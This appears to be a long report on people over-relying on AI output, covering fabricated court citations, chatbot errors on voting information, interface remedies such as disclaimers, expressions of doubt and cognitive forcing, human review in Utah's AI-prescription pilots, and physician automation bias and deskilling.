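Courts provide some of the best data on accepted errors because the other side has a reason to check every citation and judges publish their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court documents. He says these are typically invented citations but include other AI-generated arguments, and that the database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

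Many of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it had 1,492 entries from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The worldwide quarterly total appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the fall doesn't show that people have become more careful. When models invent fewer court cases, users will cite fewer of them even if they check no more than before.

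Delays in finding cases may also explain part of the fall. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of 2025. If the quarters are based on decision dates, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

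Government lawyers make the same mistake. In a 2026 High Court case in London, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a precedent that does not exist. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The *Guardian* understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. So she may have seen the answer without asking a chatbot, like the participants in the film experiments whose screens showed the AI's answer automatically.

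A police case from the same year involved delegation rather than a false citation, so a search for invented citations would not have found it. An officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" personal statement it could write. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) recounts that the Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The objection would stand even if every fact in the statement were true, because the court needed the mother's own account.

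### Wrong answers about voting

Tests of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 measured only whether the output was accurate, not whether anybody used it, as somebody had in the court cases. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study that put questions from popular Google searches to seven chatbots and AI search tools. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

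McQue (2026) reported the result to a wider audience for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found similar results on the ordinary website.

The researchers wrote the questions and collected the answers themselves, so no voter received them and the test has no acceptance rate. Many of the errors would do little damage. Gardner reported that 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12 percent were potentially misleading.

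Suppose 100,000 voters had asked the same questions and 5.9 percent of them, or 5,900 people, had received misleading answers. Some would have already known the right date, some would have checked with their local election office, and some would not have voted anyway. The number who lost their vote might be 50 or 3,000, and the test results are not enough to tell which. To estimate the number, researchers could ask a sample of voters what a chatbot had told them, compare the answers with the local rules, and check public voting records to see who voted.

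### How much harm there is

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that over-reliance on language models may not be a pressing problem, since the known cases of harm are often isolated. Charlotin also plays down the numbers in his own subject. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Courts around the world handle far more than 2,334 cases, and opponents are good at finding invented citations.

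Ibrahim and colleagues reply that the evidence is thin partly because valid measures are lacking. They add that chatbots are still new and that waiting for proof would be a mistake, particularly for harms that develop slowly, such as the loss of skills.

None of the conversation studies checked whether a representative set of answers was correct and then followed what users did with them. Incident databases leave out harm that nobody notices, and the election tests did not involve voters. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare, especially in private life, which has no equivalent of an opposing lawyer checking citations in court.

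But poor measurement doesn't show that harm is common either. Experiments show that people often accept wrong answers when researchers supply them, and the court cases show that some people do so at work, with serious results. Both findings are consistent with total harm that is modest or very large. The case for acting now is strongest where one accepted error can kill somebody, and weaker for a tool that suggests recipes. A hospital can justify checking how often its own staff accept errors without knowing the worldwide rate.

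Researchers could narrow the range without collecting any new conversations. Biswas and Lin identified more than 260,000 replies in which users accepted a checkable answer. Fact-checkers could review a random 2,000 of those answers to estimate how often users accept a wrong one. Doing the same for answers that users checked or challenged would show whether users question wrong answers more often than right ones.

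## How model and interface changes affect reliance

A developer whose users accept too much wrong output can change the model, the interface or both. The second half of Microsoft's framework sets three design goals for such changes: users should have realistic expectations of the AI, get signals about when to verify its output, and be able to verify it easily. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived these goals from obstacles they saw in several studies. They warn that measures against over-reliance can backfire, so each team has to test its own.

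The hospital summary tool could serve all three goals at once. An introductory screen could explain that the tool often misses allergies in scanned letters. A mark could then appear on any summary of a record that contains scanned letters, and clicking the mark could open them.

### Realistic expectations

Microsoft wants users to know what kinds of mistakes an AI makes, how often it makes them and, in simple terms, how it works. For example, a team should find out whether users understand that generative AI creates content and doesn't merely retrieve it. Schwartz did not understand this when he failed to find *Varghese*.

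The easiest measure to add is a disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It should make users less sure of the output and more likely to check it. But the same line appears under right and wrong answers, so it can't help users decide which ones to check. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes two more ways a disclaimer might fail. Users may stop noticing a warning they see all the time, or they may take it as a sign of openness and trust the system more.

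*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of presenting a language model's advice to 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated numbers from images, first alone and then with the advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with its answer left implicit. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, probably because people also rejected more good advice. In some cases, people became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

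Stating the system's overall accuracy has a similar weakness. It can correct how much people rely on the system, but it doesn't show them which answers are wrong. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time alone, and can't tell the system's good answers from its bad ones, should always follow it if it is 90 percent accurate and always ignore it if it is 60 percent accurate. In Guo and colleagues' terms, an overall figure can reduce reliance loss but not discrimination loss. Separate figures for typed records and scanned letters could help with both.

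A warning can also change what people think of an AI without changing its effect on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

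- a notice that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong
- the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being

The plain notice had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not reliably change how right people thought they were or whether they planned to repair the relationship.

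The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect of interest. Their results don't rule out that the warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.20, so a small benefit is still possible. Quarrels also differ from factual questions in that they may have no correct answer to look up. Even so, a product team that asked users only whether they trusted the chatbot less would have concluded that the warnings worked.

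Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues recommend improving the model itself, for example by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before it validates the user's view. This approach doesn't depend on users noticing a banner and acting on it.

### Doubt in the model's wording

A disclaimer covers everything a model produces, whereas a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" can mark a single answer as uncertain. Ideally, the phrase would appear mostly in wrong answers and prompt the user to check them.

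In an early test, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft Copilot's 2023 output, and half of them were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in impersonal language ("It's not clear, but").

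| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Minutes per question | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 | — |

Having the AI express doubt in the first person raised accuracy by nine percentage points without slowing people down overall, but it also made them less willing to use the system. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People without AI did at least as well as any other group and finished faster, as expected given that the AI was wrong half the time.

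The researchers added the doubt at random, so it gave no information about whether an answer was right. It still helped more with wrong answers than it hurt with right ones, probably because doubt led people to look for better information. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, doubt raised participants' accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the AI was right. Participants reported using their own web search for 34 percent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 percent of the others.

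OpenAI warned that GPT-4's hedging might make users trust it more. Kim, Liao and colleagues found no sign of this. People rated the system about equally trustworthy whether or not it expressed doubt.

The phrase that opens an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different openings, including 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent for "I would answer it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". All the percentages in the list are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The large differences show how much a developer can change reliance by training a model to prefer one phrase over another. If a model opened most of its correct answers with "I'm not sure", users might disregard many of them.

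### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think before they can accept an output. It should work even when the output doesn't indicate uncertainty. In the best-known test, which predates ChatGPT, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

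In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was uncertain. Of the three forcing designs, one made people click to see the suggestion, one made them make their own choice first, and one made them wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| Design | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
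|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | — |
| Ordinary AI designs | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent, which cancelled most of the gain. For the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a display of the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

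People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Across all the AI designs, people who liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, it raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. But both groups got better at identifying the ingredient.

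Later research is less encouraging. Having to ask for the AI's answer made little difference in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, so requiring a click may achieve little. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before giving feedback on the AI's work, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

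People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who considered changes accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The researchers credit the assumptions exercise with reducing over-reliance, but it did not significantly outperform having no exercise. Participants thought considering changes was more helpful. The exercises did not noticeably increase the overall mental effort people reported.

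*Who Does What?* (2026) also cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who can become numb to frequent interruptions. A pop-up on every summary would probably train them to click "OK". A developer would do better to interrupt them only when an error is unusually likely or dangerous, such as when a record contains scanned letters and the doctor is about to prescribe penicillin.

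### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Signals do little to reduce over-reliance if checking takes too long. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, often without realising it. Accepting an answer takes no effort but carries a risk of error. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough that avoiding this risk is worth the effort.

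Suppose 2 percent of summaries are wrong, and each wrong one causes a doctor an hour of extra work. Accepting a summary unchecked then adds 1.2 minutes of work on average, so a doctor who considers only their own time will skip a check that requires a six-minute search through the record. If a link shows the relevant line in 20 seconds, checking saves time on average. A long explanation would not make checking worthwhile for this doctor if verifying it also took six minutes.

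Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five maze studies with 731 people. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance because solving the maze alone was hard and tracing the route was much easier. In other studies, over-reliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow. A highlighted line, for example, is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". Over-reliance also fell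 when people could earn more for a correct answer.

A route highlighted on a maze is close to an ideal explanation because the reader can check it using only the maze. A language model's explanation often contains further claims that the reader would have to look up, so it can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of explanations and of links to sources. They asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI, which was right half the time, gave either an answer alone or an answer with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

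| Added to the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Minutes spent when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

People accepted answers without explanations or sources more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations worked better, raising acceptance of right answers by six points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by ten, but people spent half a minute longer on each wrong answer.

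The researchers easily produced explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. Nine of the 16 people in a smaller study treated ChatGPT's supporting details as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answer. A reader who believes this may take a plausible explanation as evidence that the model worked carefully, even though it might have written an equally plausible one for the opposite answer.

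Some explanations contradicted themselves. One answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by figures that made it about half. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of this gap. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions. This would be easy to try, but it would miss errors in a summary that is internally consistent.

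### Conversational chatbots and verification buttons

A chatbot's tone can also make wrong information more believable. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University account, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one prompt and received false information, some of it absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

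The researchers also varied the help people had for checking answers. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and some had neither an icon nor a button. The button showed whether evidence supported the answer. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of the people given the optional button clicked it.

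These results favour a working check over another warning. But people who chose to click the optional button may already have been suspicious, so its apparent effect could come from doubts they had before using it. The required button avoids most of this problem. Because all of the information was false, the experiment couldn't show whether verification also helps people accept true information or just makes them suspicious of everything.

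A developer could therefore combine a less chatty tone with a quick check. The change in tone may hurt business if users enjoy the conversation, but that loss is easier to justify for a health assistant than for a chatbot that suggests birthday games.

### How remedies backfire

Microsoft warns that the mere presence of sources can make people trust an answer more. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found some evidence of this in a study of 308 participants, 189 of whom never opened a source. Adding sources to a wrong answer that had no explanation raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. In the 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, one participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it.

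However, greater confidence did not lead to more accepted errors in the 2025 experiment. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37 percent of the time if they opened a source, 24 percent if they had sources but opened none, and about 20 percent if they had no sources. Part of the difference may reflect which people chose to open sources. More importantly, every source in the experiment was real and relevant. A link to an invented case could raise readers' confidence just as much without giving them any useful information.

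General caution can backfire by turning over-reliance into under-reliance. The effects of first-person doubt on right and wrong answers allow a rough estimate of when this happens. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and expresses doubt about all of them:

| Wrong answers from the AI | Extra correct decisions when the AI is wrong | Correct decisions lost when the AI is right | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
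| 500 | 42 | 15 | 27 more correct |
| 100 | 8 | 27 | 19 fewer correct |

With these figures, constant doubt helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 26 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that people react the same way to a more accurate AI, which may not be true, and it treats all mistakes as equally serious. In medicine, rejecting a correct summary might waste only ten minutes, while accepting a wrong one could kill someone. A hospital might therefore reasonably tolerate 27 unnecessary rejections to avoid eight dangerous acceptances.

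Better targeting would reduce this trade-off. If the model expressed doubt about all 100 wrong answers and only 100 of the 900 right ones, people would gain about eight correct decisions and lose three. Developers therefore need both to make the model better at recognising its likely errors and to find out how users respond when it expresses doubt.

### What a fair test has to measure

A fair test should measure how often people accept wrong output and how often they reject correct output. It should randomly assign users to the old design, the new design and, where possible, no AI. The group without AI matters because a remedy can make a harmful product better and still leave people worse off than if they had worked alone. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people whose interface used cognitive forcing identified the right ingredient 27 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared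 with 49 percent for people who had no AI.

A team then needs to adjust the results to reflect how often the real product is wrong. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, people answered 52.6 percent of questions correctly when shown only sources, and 51.5 percent when also shown an explanation. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, adding the explanation would have raised accuracy from 69 percent to 74. Both figures are still below the 90 percent people would get by simply copying the AI. Because the better design depends on the model, the team should recalculate after an upgrade and preferably run the test again.

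The team should also measure time. Suppose the hospital is choosing between an allergy list that takes five seconds to read and a forced wait of 30 seconds, and each would prevent five changed treatments a month. Over 10,000 summaries, the list would take about 14 hours of doctors' time and the wait about 83. Microsoft recommends measuring satisfaction as well as accuracy and time. Satisfaction scores can show whether people will abandon the product or turn the feature off, but they are poor evidence that the feature works.

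Participants in a reliance study have to behave as they would at work. The rate of opening sources was 64 percent in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' small study, where people described their thoughts to a researcher over video, but 26 percent in the online experiment. A team that watched a few doctors use the summary tool could easily conclude that they all check the links.

The experiments by Buçinca, Kim and Ghosh lasted from about 15 minutes to an hour, which is too short to find out whether a warning still works after a user has seen it hundreds of times. The hospital could repeat its test after three months with the same doctors and new planted errors. If the doctors missed as many allergies as they had before the warning was introduced, the developer should remove the warning from the list of controls in the risk register.

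## How human review is organised and when it fails

Even with a good interface, doctors will miss some errors, so an organisation that uses an AI product has to decide how people will review its output. It chooses which uses to forbid, who reviews the rest, whether they do so before or after the output takes effect, how many outputs they see, how long they have for each, and whether they can overrule the AI. (EU law will require human oversight of high-risk systems but leaves many of these choices open.)

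Utah made several of these choices in public in October 2026, when a pilot of AI-issued first-time acne prescriptions began. Nolla Health runs the pilot through an app. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. About 10 to 15 minutes later, they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

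Utah can relax only its own rules for the pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the app is also a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### What the AI may not do

The app can prescribe only creams and other treatments that patients put on their skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the treatments it cannot prescribe, including all oral drugs. The app must also either block or pass to a human anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

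A reviewer has to notice each bad prescription, but software that can't select an oral drug won't prescribe one even if the reviewer is inattentive. Such limits still require correct information. If a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, the app won't block her, and a physician who reads the same questionnaire probably won't either.

Utah is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. This is a good rule for any deployer. A patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it, whereas nobody can take back a wrong dose during resuscitation.

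### Review before, after, or by sample

Physicians' involvement decreases in three stages:

| Stage | Review | Errors it can stop | Errors it can only discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: first 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before it goes out | A wrong diagnosis or treatment that shows in the photos or answers | Side effects, and problems caused by facts the patient left out |
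| 2: up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | The app prescribes, and a physician reviews every case at least weekly | Further use of a wrong treatment | A wrong treatment the patient has already used for up to a week |
| 3: later patients | A physician reviews at least 10 percent each month, plus every case with a side effect or escalation | A recurring fault, before it reaches more patients | Single errors that fall in the sample or that someone reports |

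The state and the company both describe two reviewers in the first stage and monthly samples in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology instead reports one reviewer, daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

Even at the strictest stage, the physicians may never see a patient whom the app wrongly turned away, because their role is to approve prescriptions. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, did look at such cases. Physicians judged 69 percent of the AI's referrals to a doctor appropriate, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*.

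Sampling is much better at finding recurring faults than at protecting individual patients. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes the same mistake in five of them. A random 10 percent sample has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of the five. After six months of sampling, the chance of having caught at least one is 96 percent, but by then the app has made the mistake 30 times, and about 27 of those prescriptions were never sampled.

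Looser review is also cheaper. If each review takes three minutes, those 1,000 prescriptions need 100 hours of physicians' time a month in the first stage and about five in the third. At an assumed $100 an hour, the first stage's two reviews per prescription cost $10, about twice the app's introductory price of $4.99 a month. The company therefore has a strong reason to move to the next stage quickly, so it is sensible to require the state's written approval first.

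The same pressure could make reviews shorter. The state's published answers set no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many reviews one physician can do in a day. A deployer could time a few careful reviews and schedule enough physicians to allow that much time for each one.

Physicians have real authority in the first stage because no prescription can go out without them. In later stages they have less control but remain just as responsible, since every prescription still carries a supervising physician's licence. This is true even in the third stage, when physicians may never look at nine in ten prescriptions. Patients keep the right to sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service.

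One of the supervising physicians is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, which makes outside checks more important. The state says independent auditors will examine records of the app's decisions and try to bypass its limits. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts the app back under full physician review.

### Evidence for loosening review

To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement between the app and physicians, no serious adverse events, and no case where the app failed to block a patient it should have. Agreement is the weakest of these tests because it depends on how carefully the physicians review the cases.

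Suppose the app is wrong about eight of the first 100 patients. If the physicians catch all eight errors, agreement is 92 percent and the app fails, but if they catch only four, agreement is 96 percent and it passes. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the app's recommendations in earlier real cases. That level of agreement could mean the app is very good or that the clinicians deferred to it.

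A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If each independently misses half of the errors, together they miss a quarter. But if a persuasive recommendation misleads both in the same cases, they still miss half. At least one physician should therefore choose a treatment from the photos and answers before seeing what the app chose. The company could also add to the queue some invented patient cases with known errors.

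The samples are also small. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true rate from 89 to 98 percent. If no serious events occur among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and if none occur among 500, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. The state says the app must meet its targets across "hundreds of cases", but the first stage covers only 100 patients.

Utah has already tightened the equivalent test for renewals. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medications. This is an improvement, because 240 blood-pressure renewals would be weak evidence of how the AI handles antidepressants. Nolla could similarly report its results by treatment and severity.

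A physician's agreement also doesn't guarantee that a treatment is still appropriate, because the physician could correctly agree that a renewal matches the old prescription when the patient should be taking something else. In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that Doctronic's patients might stay on outdated treatments without reassessment. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

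Before review moves from the first stage to the second, a deployer should measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch and establish that patients would be safe if a mistake went uncorrected for a week. Moving to sampling requires stronger evidence, showing that the remaining errors are rare and mild enough to leave most of them unreviewed and that patients can recognise and report the ones that matter.

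### Whether clinicians catch the errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In summer 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

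Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases for physicians with the flawed recommendations, compared with 90.5 percent for the others.

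These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors affected only the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so not everyone saw the errors.

The comparison group had accurate AI advice, so the trial shows the effect of the planted errors but not whether physicians with a flawed AI did worse than they would have done without AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a university talk, wrongly calls the comparison group "unassisted".

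A study of skin doctors is closer to the Utah reviewers' work, although it was not randomised and used the AI's own mistakes instead of planted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an AI that cited medical sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

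In 48 decisions, a physician who was right at first saw a wrong answer from the AI. They kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65 percent. What mattered most was whether the AI's sources appeared to back it up:

| Physician's view of the AI's sources | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports its answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
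| None supports its answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The physicians usually rejected wrong answers that were badly supported but often accepted those with convincing sources. Each group contained few wrong answers, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, a deployer that tests its reviewers only on obvious errors will overestimate how many errors they catch.

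Having physicians decide before they consult an AI does not guarantee that their review will improve on the AI's answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) that compared using an AI for a first opinion with using it for a second. Both approaches beat conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A review step can therefore help an organisation meet its obligations, or reassure patients, without making the answers more accurate.

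### Whether AI training helps

The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still accepted AI errors, so training is not enough. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group.

KAUST credits AI training with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in another trial. The figure appears to come from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which all 60 physicians took the training before the experiment began. If so, the training can't explain the gain, since both groups had it.

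To isolate that effect, researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each given either accurate or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered untrained physicians' scores by 20 points and trained physicians' scores by 10, training would have halved the drop. Researchers should also check that trained physicians don't reject more of the accurate advice. Until someone runs such a trial, a deployer shouldn't lower its estimate of accepted errors because its staff have taken a course.

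Training reviewers on a particular product may work better than a general course. If an app often mistakes rosacea for acne, for example, reviewers could learn to look for that error.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers also need to stay good at the work they are checking. If an AI does most of that work, they get less practice, and their reviews could get worse even if the review rules stay the same.

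The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

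The study was observational, so *Augmentation or erosion?* lists several possible explanations for the fall other than the AI. The season or some other trend may have mattered, or the patients may have been different. For example, if doctors kept using the AI for the patients they worried about most, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, but the interval doesn't rule out the other explanations.

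A Norwegian study has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
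| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| What doctors had to find | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Found before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% inexperienced |
| Found without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% inexperienced |

The rise among the seven inexperienced doctors disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and those three had found polyps less often than the group's average from the start.

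The Norwegian data cast doubt on the Polish result but don't refute it. For experienced doctors, they are still compatible with a fall in detection rate from 28 to about 23 percent. The AI also hadn't raised these doctors' detection rate while they used it, so they may never have depended on it much. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could have hidden a loss as easily as they could have created an apparent one in Poland.

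AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors.

None of these studies measured whether doctors got worse at catching an AI's mistakes. If a reviewer's ability to catch them fell by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in Poland, a reviewer who used to catch 50 errors in 100 would catch 40.

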